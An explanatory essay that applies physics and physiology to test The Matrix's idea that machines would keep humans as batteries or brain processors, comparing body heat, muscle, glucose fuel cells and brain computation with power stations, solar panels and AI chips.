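# Why human bodies would be poor batteries or processors for a machine intelligence

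## The idea that machines would farm people, and what it takes to test it

The idea that intelligent machines would keep humans alive to use their bodies is known mainly from *The Matrix*, the 1999 science-fiction film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski. In the film, the machines use the energy that living bodies give off. In a common variant, they use human brains as processors. Both are engineering claims that anyone with some knowledge of physics and physiology can check. Researchers on AI risk make a different argument, that people would come to harm because a machine has other uses for the sunlight, land and atoms they depend on.

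### Morpheus's explanation

Morpheus, who leads a small crew of free humans around the year 2199, makes the film's case for farming people in part of one speech. He has just woken the hacker Neo from the simulated world in which nearly everyone else still lives. He tells Neo that people built AI in the early twenty-first century, that a war followed, and that humans blocked out the sky because the machines then ran on solar power. The machines turned to human bodies instead. In Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, a transcript of the film, Morpheus claims that a person gives off more than 25,000 BTUs of heat, as well as more bioelectricity than a 120-volt battery. (A BTU, or British thermal unit, is the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, about 1,055 joules.) Combined with "a form of fusion", he says, this gave the machines all the energy they would ever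 need. He says they now grow people in endless fields and liquefy the dead to feed them intravenously to the living. He ends by holding up a battery to show what the machines have turned people into.

The film's makers seem to have meant this literally. Bill Pope, the cinematographer, said in the April 1999 issue of *American Cinematographer* that the machines put human bodies in pods, "using them as batteries drawing off the BTUs we produce".

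The dark sky matters more to the physics than the numbers do, because crops need sunlight and nearly all human food depends on them. The entertainment site Game Rant objects that the machines could not then feed their captives. Recycling the dead as food would not make up the shortfall, since a body at death contains only the small part of a lifetime's food that the person did not burn. The energy in the pods must therefore come from somewhere else, and the only other source in the speech is fusion, which Morpheus mentions once in passing. The astronomer Brotherton (2009) concluded that machines with enough fusion to grow food for people would get more energy by using the fusion directly.

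### Brains as processors

The processor version appears in "Goliath", a short story that Neil Gaiman wrote for the film's official website after reading the script, according to JWE's *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*. A stranger tells the narrator, a bookkeeper in a simulated London, that a missile has struck two hundred thousand people who were wired in parallel to form the central processing unit (the part of a computer that carries out instructions). A backup set will soon take over. Later the machines speed up the simulation while they plan their defence, and the narrator lives through ten years in thirty-seven minutes. That is about 140,000 times normal speed, which no living nerve cell could manage. Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics*, a fan's summary of the story, quotes his later view that people are processing units "or just cheap memory chips for some computer the size of the world", and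 that they dream with whatever part of their brains the machines are not using.

The screenwriter August (2009), in *Why do the machines need humans?*, made a different case for using brains. He thought the battery made no sense and suggested "organic CPUs" instead, drafting a new line for Morpheus in which the human brain is slow and imperfect but can imagine and create as silicon cannot. Gaiman's machines use brains to crunch numbers and store information, which computers already do, so his version depends on whether brains do it more efficiently. August's depends on whether brains can do something the machines cannot, and on whether anyone could get a captive brain to do it.

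Many sources say that an early script of *The Matrix* had people as processors, and that the studio changed it for fear that audiences would not follow. The evidence for this is thin. Game Rant asserts that the Wachowskis "have said" they planned a neural network, but cites no interview and treats the studio's motive as a rumour. The blog Dedoimedo repeats the story based on what its author could find online. The software engineer Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, is more cautious and writes of "persistent rumors".

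Older material gives the story little support. Aeonite's *I Know Kung Fu* compares a screenplay dated April 8, 1996 with the finished film and lists many changes, but it doesn't mention processors. However, it doesn't quote the passage on why the machines keep people. It also covers only one draft, which cannot settle the matter, since WhatCulture's *The Matrix* counts fourteen drafts over five and a half years.

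The script did confuse the studio. Lana Wachowski told Probst that hardly anybody in Hollywood understood it. But in SlashFilm's *The Wachowskis' Pitch For The Matrix Was Like Nothing The Producers Had Seen Before*, the Warner Brothers executive Lorenzo di Bonaventura recalls colleagues asking how a man could sit in a room and yet be living in a machine. They were baffled by the simulated world, which stayed in the film. August, who works in the film industry, offered the processor idea in 2009 as his own fix and did not mention an earlier draft.

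None of these accounts includes a draft with the processor version or a statement by the Wachowskis confirming that one existed. Unless such evidence turns up, "Goliath" seems the most likely origin of the rumour. Matrix Resolutions speculates that the narrator's words "could very well be what the Wachowskis originally had in mind", and after a few repetitions people could take a guess like that for fact. Whether the idea would work doesn't depend on who had it first.

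### Energy, heat and computation

Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is the rate at which energy is released or used, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A 2,000-watt kettle uses 360,000 joules in three minutes, while a 10-watt lamp takes ten hours to use as much. Morpheus doesn't say how long a body takes to produce his 25,000 BTUs, so the figure could describe a strong source or a weak one. The critic Kevin Carr, whom Wheeler quotes, puts the body's output at 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs a day, or 73 to 122 watts. This is the metabolic rate, the power that a living body releases from food, and it is roughly 100 watts for a resting or lightly active adult. The film also gives a figure of 120 volts. Voltage is the push behind an electric current, not a measure of energy or power, and it can be very large when the energy is tiny, as in the spark from a doorknob on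 a dry day.

Wheeler points out that the film's characters talk of batteries when they mean generators. A battery holds energy that somebody put there and gives it back until it runs flat. A generator converts energy from one form to another, as a bicycle dynamo does when it powers a lamp, and the lamp goes out soon after the rider stops pedalling. Brotherton remarks that people do not store much energy, and that the heat they release is gone once they have released it. So the pods can only work as generators that turn food into heat, and they need a steady supply of food.

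A converter also cannot give out more energy than it takes in, because energy is conserved: it changes form, but the total stays the same. A body can draw down its fat for a while, but over a lifetime it cannot release more energy than its food contained. Game Rant criticizes the film on these grounds, since the machines would have to put at least as much energy into their human fields as they hoped to get out.

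They would get it out, moreover, in a poor form. Heat does useful work only as it flows from something hot to something cooler, and the smaller the difference in temperature, the smaller the share of the heat that any engine can turn into work. The largest possible share is the Carnot limit, after the French engineer Sadi Carnot:

Carnot limit = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), with both in kelvin.

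A full bath at 40 °C (313 kelvin) in a room at 20 °C (293 kelvin) holds far more heat than a kettle needs to boil, but a perfect engine could turn only about 6 per cent of that heat into work, and less as the water cooled. For steam at 550 °C in the same room, the limit is about 64 per cent. Body temperature is much closer to that of the bathwater than to that of the steam. In a parody of the film's scene that circulates online as *The Matrix*, Neo interrupts Morpheus to point out that power plants become less efficient as their turbines run cooler, and that anyone with food to spare for people would do better to burn it.

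Testing the processor version requires another unit, operations per joule. It measures how much computing a system does with a given amount of energy, much as kilometres per litre measure how far a car goes on its fuel. An operation is one elementary step of computation, such as adding two digits in a column of figures. In a chip it may be one multiplication, and in a brain, by analogy, it is one signal crossing a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. The analogy is loose, so any comparison of brains with chips is only rough. A machine that performs a billion operations a second on 10 watts gets 100 million from each joule. One that performs five billion a second on 100 watts is faster but gets only 50 million, so the slower machine is the better choice when energy is scarce.

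### What to count, and what to compare

All these figures depend on what engineers call the system boundary, which separates the energy uses that are counted from those that are not. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which is very little for what it does, and admirers of the brain often count only that. The whole body uses about 100 watts, including the brain's share, so counting the body cuts the operations per joule to a fifth, even though the brain is doing the same work. The figure falls again if we include the energy used to produce and store food, such as that for tractors, fertiliser and cold stores. Under the film's dark sky, the crops would also need artificial light. In an answer on a science-fiction forum, Lazzerruss follows the energy from fusion to lamps, plants, people, and back to heat and electricity, and calls the whole arrangement absurd.

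The film's idea looks plausible largely because Morpheus counts only the energy that comes out of the body. If the food that goes in is left out, a body looks like a small heater that never needs refuelling. Once the food is included, the body runs on fuel like any other heater. Comparisons between brains and chips must also include what each needs to run. A chip needs memory, cooling and a power station, so a comparison that includes the farm that feeds the brain but leaves out the chip's power station is worthless.

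Besides counting all the resources that farming people would use, a test of the idea must consider opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of those resources. A human body does produce heat, and a brain does process information, but that doesn't make either a sensible choice for the machines. A cyclist on a stationary bicycle can charge a telephone, yet electricity companies don't generate power that way. The machines in the film have several alternatives. They could run on their fusion alone, or burn the food they now pump into the pods. They could also use heat from underground, since one of Morpheus's crew mentions that the last human city lies deep in the earth, where it is still warm. If they wanted livestock, Wheeler suggests cows, which eat only vegetation and would not rebel.

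Wheeler concedes all this in his own defence of the film. He proposes that the machines have a law under which anything without a purpose must die, and that they made people into a power source to give them a purpose and so avoid a genocide that would have split the machines' own society. The explanation is ingenious, but it means the machines keep people alive for legal and political reasons, and would do so however little power people produced. The claim that machines would want human bodies for their output is harder to defend, because it requires a body to beat the best available alternative after counting everything needed to maintain and use it.

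## Energy in and energy out: the body as a power source

Suppose the machines keep one adult in a pod on 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, a plausible ration for someone who hardly moves. (A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and is the "calorie" on food labels.) The food then supplies

2,000 × 4,184 J ÷ 86,400 s = 97 watts,

and if the person neither gains nor loses weight, 97 watts must also come out. This is the person's metabolic rate. It lies at the bottom of the normal range, which UCSD's *The Human Machine*, a set of physics lecture notes, puts at 100 to 150 watts for diets of 2,000 to 3,000 kcal. The rate depends heavily on activity. Starner (1996), who wanted to know whether a wearable computer could run on its wearer's energy, lists 81 watts for sleep, 116 for sitting, 407 for a fast hike and 1,630 for a sprint.

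Nearly all of this power leaves a resting body as heat. The heart's work ends up warming the blood and the vessels, and the brain turns its 20 watts into heat as well. Ward, in *Science Behind the Fiction*, an article on the film for the television channel Syfy, makes the common mistake of arguing that the machines would lose whatever energy the body spends on its heartbeat and thoughts. In principle, the machines could collect all 97 watts, but heat at body temperature can do very little work.

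Ward also quotes *The Animatrix*, a companion film that describes the machines' power supply as the "bioelectric thermal and kinetic energy of the human body". Engineers have tried to harvest all of these, usually to run small medical or portable devices, so the film's claim can be compared with measurements.

### Morpheus's figures

Morpheus's 25,000 BTUs, at 1,055 joules each, come to 26 million joules. The person in the pod releases 8.4 million joules a day, so this is a little over three days of body heat. If Morpheus meant a daily output, the person would have to produce 305 watts around the clock while lying still, which would take 6,300 kcal a day. That rate falls between carpentry and hiking on Starner's list. If he meant an hourly output, the rate would be 7,300 watts, more than four times that of a sprinter.

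A battery's energy is its voltage multiplied by the charge it can deliver, so a 120-volt battery can hold almost any amount. Starner puts an AA cell at about 10,000 joules. Eighty of them in series make a 120-volt battery holding 800,000 joules, which the person in the pod gives off in less than two and a half hours. Ten car batteries in series also make 120 volts but hold far more energy. Morpheus is therefore right about the amount of energy if the battery is small enough, but he is wrong to call it bioelectricity, because almost all of it is heat.

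### Body heat

For a body at 37 °C (310 kelvin) in a room at 20 °C (293 kelvin), the Carnot limit is

1 − 293 ÷ 310 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent.

The most power any engine could get from the person's heat is therefore 97 × 0.055 = 5.3 watts. Starner did the same calculation for a seated person and found 6.4 watts in a room at 20 °C, or 3.7 watts at 27 °C. He then subtracted a quarter, because about that much of the heat leaves the skin and lungs as water vapour even without visible sweating, and an engine would have to condense the vapour to recover it. The same correction reduces the figure for the person in the pod to 4 watts.

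Real devices get much less, partly because they can't use the full difference between core and room temperature that the calculation assumes. The heat has to cross flesh, skin, the device and a layer of air. The temperature falls a little at each stage, and only the fall across the device can produce power. *Advancing Wearable Technologies with Hydrogels*, a review of materials for such devices, gives 2 to 5 °C as the usual difference available to them, and *Critical Design Strategy of Thermogalvanic Hydrogels for Low‐Grade Heat Harvesting* describes one on a person's arm that ran on 1.7 °C. If the skin is at about 305 kelvin, the Carnot limit is 1.6 per cent for a 5 °C difference and 0.6 per cent for 1.7 °C. A thicker device would take a larger share of the fall in temperature, but it would also insulate the skin, so less heat would flow through it.

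The body also limits how much heat an engine can draw from the skin. When something cools the skin, its blood vessels constrict and its temperature drops towards that of whatever is touching it. Starner pointed out that the place where an engine draws its heat would therefore become the coolest part of the body. He thought a full suit could partly prevent this, but nobody would want to wear one. His more practical proposal was a neck brace, which he estimated would yield at most 0.20 to 0.32 watts.

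Most devices of this kind are thermoelectric generators, solid blocks of semiconductor in which a difference in temperature drives an electric current. Engineers rate the material by a number called zT, which is high if it conducts electricity well, conducts heat badly and produces a large voltage for each degree. The best efficiency of such a generator is

Carnot limit × (√(1 + zT) − 1) ÷ (√(1 + zT) + cold temperature ÷ hot temperature).

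The hydrogel review gives a zT of 0.8 to 1.2 for flexible materials, which corresponds to an efficiency of 15 to 20 per cent of the Carnot limit at the small temperature differences found on skin. Rigid materials do somewhat better. *Coupled Vacancy and Phonon‐Scattering Engineering Drive Defect Evolution Toward Multifunctional High‐Performance Bi2Te3 Thermoelectrics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an alloy with an average zT of 1.47 and a generator that converted 7.1 per cent of the heat into electricity across a difference of 208 °C. A human body cannot provide that temperature difference. With its hot side at 39 °C, already warmer than healthy skin, and in still air at 20 °C, the same generator produced 27.3 microwatts (millionths of a watt) per square centimetre.

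The hydrogel review reports a better figure for a device designed for body heat, 44 microwatts per square centimetre in still air and 156.5 with air blowing over it. A suit covering the whole body would produce less per square centimetre, because a small patch can draw heat from the flesh around it, whereas the suit can use only the 97 watts the body gives off. If the suit has a 5 °C difference across it and reaches a fifth of the Carnot limit, it converts about 0.33 per cent of that heat, or 0.3 watts. Matching the small device's still-air output across a person's skin, about 1.7 square metres according to UBC's *Food as Energy* (2019), would produce 0.75 watts. At the suit's efficiency, that would take more than 220 watts of heat, over twice what the person gives off. Better insulation might raise the suit's output to about half a watt.

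*Advances in Wearable Thermoelectric Devices* describes a demonstration that looks more impressive than this, a glove with 200 pairs of thermoelectric elements that lit a row of lamps. However, the heat came from a hot bottle, so according to the review the result has limited relevance to body heat. Other reports give only a voltage. In *Ionic Conductive Textiles for Wearable Technology*, a fibre device on someone's arm produced 284 millivolts from a temperature difference of 2.6 °C. As with Morpheus's 120 volts, the power can't be calculated from the voltage alone.

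The film's pods would avoid part of the difficulty. Liquid around the body touches all of the skin and stops sweat from evaporating, and it could carry the heat to a large engine that works better than any thermoelectric device. The liquid must still be cooler than the body, or heat won't flow into it. With the liquid at 34 °C, the Carnot limit is 4.6 per cent, or 4.4 watts, and some of that has to run the pumps. The machines might do better by letting the cold side of the engine cool further, since a world without sunlight would not stay at 20 °C for long. With the cold side at freezing point, the limit rises to 12 per cent and the person yields at most 11.6 watts. This is the most favourable version of the body-heat idea, and it requires the machines to keep the person warm in freezing surroundings.

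### Muscle

A muscle converts chemical energy directly into movement instead of working as a heat engine, so the Carnot limit doesn't hold it to 5.5 per cent efficiency. The UCSD notes put its efficiency at 18 to 26 per cent, and *Biomechanical Energy Harvesting* (Donelan et al., 2008) gives a peak of about 25 per cent. Four or five joules of food energy therefore produce about one joule of work.

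Of the 97 watts in the daily ration, a body needs about 81 to stay alive while asleep, which leaves 16 for exercise such as pedalling. At 25 per cent efficiency, that exercise yields 4 watts of mechanical power, averaged over the day, and at 20 per cent it yields 3.2. A generator would lose some of this. The rest of the food energy leaves the body as heat, from which a perfect heat engine could extract another 5 watts, for a total of about 9.

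The share of food energy that becomes work rises with extra food, because the energy needed to stay alive doesn't rise in proportion. In the UCSD notes, someone who spends a hard day digging or cycling eats perhaps twice as much as usual, 4,000 kcal, and does 400 to 500 kcal of external work. That is 60 to 70 watts over eight hours, or 19 to 24 watts averaged over twenty-four. The food supplies an average of 194 watts over the same twenty-four hours, so 10 to 12 per cent of its energy becomes work. Donelan and colleagues call an output of 100 watts easily sustainable, while the UCSD notes describe holding it for much of the day as very hard. The two descriptions probably refer to different lengths of time. According to the same notes, even the best athletes manage only about 200 watts for a few hours and 300 to 400 for half an hour.

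People can't pedal all day and do anything else, so engineers have looked for power in movements that people make anyway. Starner went through them one by one. Breathing out against a mask offers about 1 watt, of which a small turbine might recover 0.4. The heart delivers 0.93 watts to the blood in the aorta, but a turbine there would add to the heart's load, perhaps dangerously. Typing yields between 7 and 19 thousandths of a watt. Walking looked much the best. If a person of 68 kilograms drops 5 centimetres onto the heel twice a second, the power available is

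68 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.05 m × 2 per second = 67 watts,

and Starner hoped to recover 5 to 8 watts of it with a spring and generator in the shoe, or with a plastic film that produces electric charge when it bends. This turned out to be optimistic. By 2008 the best shoe devices produced 0.8 watts, according to Donelan and colleagues.

Donelan and colleagues built a knee brace that generates electricity by helping the leg muscles brake. As the leg swings forward in each step, the muscles behind the thigh use energy to slow the lower leg before the foot lands. The brace carries a small generator with gears and a one-way clutch, and a computer connects the generator only towards the end of the swing. The generator then does some of the braking, much as the motor of a hybrid car does. Six men walked on a treadmill at 1.5 metres per second with a device on each leg. They produced 4.8 watts of electricity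 on average, and their metabolic rate rose by 5 watts compared with walking with the device switched off. With a hand crank and a generator of the same quality, producing that much electricity would raise metabolic rate by far more, about 31 watts. However, the increase during walking varied so much between the men (the standard deviation was 21 watts) that the 5-watt average is a very imprecise estimate.

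The comparison leaves out a larger use of energy, the effort of wearing the devices. Each weighed 1.6 kilograms, and wearing them was enough to raise the metabolic rate of walking from 307 to 366 watts. The men spent about 64 watts more than in ordinary walking to generate 4.8 watts of electricity, or 13 watts of food energy per watt of electricity. Donelan and colleagues acknowledge that this is too much for most uses and expect lighter parts to reduce it. For a soldier who has to walk anyway, only the extra effort matters. A machine that keeps people for their power would have to supply the energy for the walk as well, a total of 371 watts, of which 1.3 per cent comes out as electricity.

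Later versions have improved on the prototype, if their makers' figures are right. MD+DI's *5 Things You Need to Know About Energy Harvesting* gives an average of 12 watts for the PowerWalk, a knee-worn harvester weighing nearly two pounds a leg. The head of Bionic Power claimed 10 to 11 watts in an interview with Power Magazine, but admitted that this would meet at best a third of the American military's needs. Donelan, whom MD+DI consulted, thinks harvesting makes much more sense away from the electricity grid. A walker there may gladly eat more to get a few watts, but the machines in the film are trying to supply the grid itself.

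### Electricity from blood sugar

The body contains electricity, but it is hard to use. A nerve cell maintains less than a tenth of a volt across its membrane by pumping charged atoms in and out, and the pumps run on energy from food. A device that drained the voltage would just make the cell pump harder. Engineers have had more success generating power from the sugar in the body's fluids.

In a glucose fuel cell, a catalyst at one electrode strips electrons from glucose. The electrons flow through an external circuit to the other electrode, where they combine with oxygen and hydrogen ions to form water. The yield is low. Complete oxidation of a glucose molecule releases 24 electrons, but cells that use enzymes or metals as catalysts typically get only two, leaving most of the fuel's energy in the product (Niyazi, Leese and colleagues, 2026, *A Review on Catalytic Nanostructured Electrodes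 for Wearable and Implantable Abiotic Glucose Fuel Cells*).

Fuel cells implanted in living animals produce very little power. *Bioelectrochemical Systems* reports that a cell in a rat's abdomen gave 38.7 microwatts at 0.57 volts. *Recent Advances in Microfluidic Biofuel Cells* reports 80 microwatts from a cell in a pigeon and 90 microwatts from five cells in a crayfish, which is enough for a heart pacemaker. Engineers hope to power implants this way because replacing an implant's battery requires another operation. The cells produce far too little for bulk power. Matching Morpheus's 120 volts would take about 210 of the rat's cells in series, and together they would deliver about 8 thousandths of a watt.

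Larger electrodes would help, up to a point. According to Niyazi and colleagues, cells with metal catalysts produce up to roughly 100 microwatts per square centimetre, so one watt would require a square metre of electrode inside the body. Their review includes far higher figures, but these come from strong sugar solutions in caustic alkali. The best is 6,200 microwatts per square centimetre, compared with 320 for the best cell in a neutral solution with about as much glucose as blood. A machine intelligence could therefore get more electricity from sugar in a tank than from sugar in a person. It could also use bacteria, which oxidize the glucose completely, last for months or years, and according to the same review have produced up to 3.6 watts per square metre from waste water. The person also couldn't burn any glucose that a fuel cell took from the blood, so the machines would have to replace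 it.

### Burning the food instead

All these outputs start from the same 97 watts of food, which a machine intelligence could instead dry and burn in a power station. Modern solid-fuel power stations convert about 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so the food would yield 97 × 0.40 ≈ 39 watts.

| Use of 97 watts of food | Power obtained | Share of the food |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect engine on all body heat, room at 20 °C | 5.3 W | 5.5% |
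| Thermoelectric suit, 5 °C across it | about 0.3 W | 0.3% |
| Muscle, before generator losses | 3 to 4 W | 3 to 4% |
| One glucose fuel cell, as measured in animals | under 0.0001 W | negligible |
| Power station | 39 W | 40% |

The power station is more than seven times as efficient as even a perfect engine running on a person's body heat. Colder surroundings would not make the person the better power source. A perfect engine at body temperature would need a cold side at 310 × 0.6 = 186 kelvin, or −87 °C, to reach 40 per cent efficiency, and a power station would also run more efficiently in such cold.

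Even if the machines wanted only warmth, a human body would be no better than a stove. The Carnot limit wouldn't matter and all 97 watts of body heat would be useful, but a stove gets 97 watts of heat from the same food. A power station with a heat pump gets more. Its 39 watts of electricity can move about three times as much heat indoors, 117 watts, and the station's waste heat adds 58, for a total of 175 watts.

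Harvesting heat from everyone would increase the total output without improving the ratio of energy out to energy in. The 8.2 billion people now alive, at 97 watts each, would release 0.8 terawatts (trillions of watts) of heat. Perfect engines, which no one can build, could extract 44 gigawatts (billions of watts) from it. The world's power stations generate about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 terawatts, so these engines would supply a little over 1 per cent of what people already produce. Thermoelectric suits, at 0.3 watts each, would supply 2.5 gigawatts, about as much as two or three large nuclear reactors. Burning the food these people eat would instead give 320 gigawatts.

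Supplying food also takes a lot of energy. For a typical Western diet, UBC estimates that farming and the rest of the food supply burn about six joules of oil for each joule that people eat, though the ratio varies greatly between foods. At that rate, supplying one person's food uses 580 watts of oil energy. A 40 per cent efficient power station would turn that into 230 watts of electricity, more than forty times the most that an engine could draw from that person's body heat.

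Oil could be left out if the farm ran on sunlight alone, but crops are poor collectors. A good wheat field in western Europe yields about 8 tonnes a hectare, or 0.8 kilograms per square metre. At 14 million joules per kilogram, and spread over the year, this is 0.36 watts per square metre, around 0.3 per cent of the sunlight that falls there. An ordinary solar panel converts about 20 per cent. To be generous to the farm, suppose that its crops store 1 per cent:

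sunlight to crop to body heat to work: 0.01 × 0.055 = 0.055 per cent

sunlight to solar panel: 20 per cent

The panel gives over 360 times as much. In a sunny place where the light averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, feeding one person would take 48 square metres of these improbably productive crops, and a perfect engine would return 5.3 watts. Panels on the same plot would produce about 1,900 watts. Neither crops nor panels would work under the film's dark sky, although Ward suggests that the machines could have built towers tall enough to reach the sunlight above it.

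### Feeding the dead to the living

The film has two possible ways around the need for crops, and one is to recycle the dead. A body stores a lot of energy. Starner calculates that a 68-kilogram person with 15 per cent fat carries about 390 million joules in the fat alone, and Donelan and colleagues compare an average person's store to that of a one-tonne battery. Morpheus's word "battery" fits only in this respect. But the store lasts only 46 days at 97 watts and, unlike the energy in a sack of grain, it runs down whether or not anyone uses the heat.

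Cole (2017), in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, worked out how many calories a human body contains, to learn whether early humans ate one another mainly for nourishment. From published chemical analyses of four men, he calculated the weight of fat and protein in each part of the body, counting 9 kcal per gram of fat and 4 per gram of protein. His average man weighs 66 kilograms and contains 143,771 kcal, of which 125,822 are in the parts that people have commonly eaten. Four men are a small sample, and Cole found no comparable data for women or children, but even an error of a factor of two would not matter for the purposes of this section.

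Over 80 years, a person on 2,000 kcal a day eats

2,000 × 365.25 × 80 = 58.4 million kcal.

The commonly eaten parts of one corpse supply 0.22 per cent of the energy a person needs from food over a lifetime, at 2,000 kcal a day. Machines that liquefied everything, bones included, would get 0.25 per cent. In a stable population each person leaves one body, so the dead could provide each of the living with 4 or 5 kcal a day, about as much as a gram of sugar, and the other 1,995 or so would have to come from another source.

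If there were no other food, the machines would have to kill some people to feed the rest. A corpse containing 126,000 kcal would feed one person for 63 days, so the machines would have to kill one person in 63 every day. The population would halve about every six weeks, falling from 8.2 billion to one person in roughly four years.

### The fusion that Morpheus mentions

That leaves fusion, which releases energy when light atomic nuclei join. Its usual fuels include deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes up about 156 of every million hydrogen atoms in sea water. People also contain deuterium because they drink water, so the machines could conceivably want human bodies as a source of it.

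The amount of deuterium in the body can be estimated from its hydrogen, which makes up about a tenth of body mass, or 7 kilograms in a 70-kilogram person. That is roughly 6,900 moles of hydrogen atoms (a mole is 6 × 10^23 of them). Of every million hydrogen atoms, 156 are deuterium, so the body contains 1.08 moles of it, or 2.2 grams. If the deuterium and its intermediate fusion products burn completely, each deuterium nucleus yields 7.2 million electronvolts, or 695 billion joules per mole. The total is about 750 billion joules.

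By comparison, a body with a metabolic rate of 97 watts gives off 245 billion joules of heat in 80 years. The deuterium in one body therefore contains about three times as much energy as the body releases in a lifetime. Nobody has built a reactor that burns deuterium completely, but the machines apparently have something like one, and they would get more energy from fusing a person's deuterium than from collecting the person's body heat.

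The machines would have no reason to get the deuterium from people, however. A litre of ordinary water contains enough deuterium to release 12 billion joules by fusion, so 63 litres, less than half a bathtub, hold as much as a human body. A perfect engine running on someone's body heat for 80 years would deliver 13 billion joules of useful work. A fusion plant that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity could produce as much from the deuterium in three litres of water.

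A fusion reactor needs a supply of energy to start, but one that produces more than it uses can charge an ordinary battery for the next start, so the machines would not need the pods for this. The people would depend on the reactor, because it has to power the lamps over their crops. If the lamps turned half of their electricity into light and the plants stored a twentieth of that light as food, both of which are optimistic assumptions, supplying one person with 97 watts of food would take 97 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05) = 3,900 watts of electricity. The machines would get back at most 5.3 watts.

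## Operations per joule: the brain against the chip

Human bodies make poor power stations, but the human brain computes on very little energy. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the power draw of one Rubin, NVIDIA's latest AI processor, at roughly 1,800 watts, enough to run ninety brains. The contrast is greater for training, when an AI system learns from data. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run one brain for 285,000 years.

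Zador and colleagues trace the difference to design. A computer stores numbers in one place and does arithmetic in another, and moving the numbers takes far more energy than the arithmetic. In a brain, the synapses do both jobs. A language model also multiplies billions of numbers at every step, whatever the input, while only a small fraction of the brain's nerve cells are active at any moment. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that the brain does roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much computing per joule as AI chips do in real use. If that is right, and if a machine intelligence could use a brain's operations for its own purposes, brains would be more useful to it than body heat.

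### Counting the brain's operations

Brains don't come with a specification sheet, so researchers estimate their speed from their parts. A nerve cell signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its axon, a thin fibre that leads to thousands of synapses. If every spike that reaches a synapse counts as one operation, then

operations per joule = number of synapses × mean firing rate ÷ power.

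Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, takes 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, a mean rate of 0.7 spikes per second and a power of 20 watts. The lower number of synapses gives

10^14 × 0.7 ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10^12,

or 3.5 trillion operations per joule. The higher number gives 35 trillion.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asked how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than thirty experts and tried four methods. The first was to estimate how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's cells and synapses in enough detail. The second was to scale up from a part of the brain whose job software can already do, such as the retina or the visual cortex. The third used the brain's energy supply to set an upper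 limit, and the fourth, which he discussed only briefly, used the communication between its cells as further evidence.

Carlsmith put most weight on the first method, which gave him a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations a second. (A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on two numbers that a computer stores as digits and an exponent.) He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10^21. Divided by 20 watts, the plausible range is 0.5 trillion to 5,000 trillion operations per joule, and 10^15 a second is 50 trillion. These figures are for a computer that could stand in for a brain. He does not call them the brain's own speed, because such a computer might work quite differently and need fewer operations.

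Sharma uses published estimates of 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second for the brain, which gives 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion operations per joule. The top of this range is 1,400 times Olin-Ammentorp's lowest figure, although both assume the brain uses 20 watts.

### Why the answers differ so much

Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for a factor of ten in the range, because nobody has counted them in a whole human brain. The average firing rate is also uncertain, because electrodes detect active cells more easily than quiet ones. Most of the remaining difference depends on what counts as an operation. Sharma explains that counting only spikes that cross synapses gives the low end of the range. The branches of the receiving cell also combine incoming signals before the cell fires, and slower chemical signals change how whole regions respond. Counting either process as computation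 raises the total. Carlsmith's first method allows between 1 and 100 floating-point operations for each spike at a synapse, which alone makes the estimate vary a hundredfold.

Silent synapses raise a similar problem. A chip running a neural network usually multiplies by every number in it, including those that don't affect the result. Counting the brain's operations the same way, with one per synapse every hundredth of a second whether or not a spike arrives, gives 10^16 operations a second for 10^14 synapses. That is over a hundred times the figure from counting only the spikes that arrive, at 0.7 per second at each synapse.

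A spike at a synapse and a multiplication in a chip are different events. The synapse releases a few packets of chemical, or sometimes none. Its effect depends on when the spike arrives and on what happened there shortly before, and it may leave a lasting change that forms part of a memory. The chip multiplies two numbers to a fixed precision and gets the same answer every time. Olin-Ammentorp calls it "undoubtedly reductive" to equate them, but does so because AI systems descend from this simplification. The closest match in a chip to a spike at a synapse is a multiplication followed by an addition, which chip makers count as two operations, so by their count the brain's figures should double. A chip would need many more than two operations to reproduce the chemistry of a synapse, and a synapse could not multiply two long numbers at all.

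*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) gives a far higher estimate than any of these, of up to 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 300,000 trillion per joule. Ma and Guo simulated small groups of nerve cells arranged in spheres, found that the groups settled into many different repeating patterns, and calculated how much information a brain could store if it used such patterns as memory. Their answer of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes assumes that nerve cells can distinguish moments as close together as the Planck time, 5 × 10^-44 seconds, the shortest interval with any meaning in current physics. Their simulation used time steps of a hundredth of a millisecond, some 10^38 times longer. To convert storage into speed, they also assumed that the brain processes everything it has stored every 50 milliseconds.

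Ma and Guo have a second method that doesn't use the Planck time. It multiplies 86 billion nerve cells by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second, the fastest rate at which a cell can recover between spikes. This gives up to 1.72 × 10^18 operations a second. With Olin-Ammentorp's average of 0.7 spikes a second, the same method gives 6 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14, in line with the ordinary estimates. At Ma and Guo's highest figure, the brain would be working at 79 per cent of the efficiency physics allows. They regard this as support for their model, but it only shows that the figure is just within the physical limit.

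### The chips of 2026

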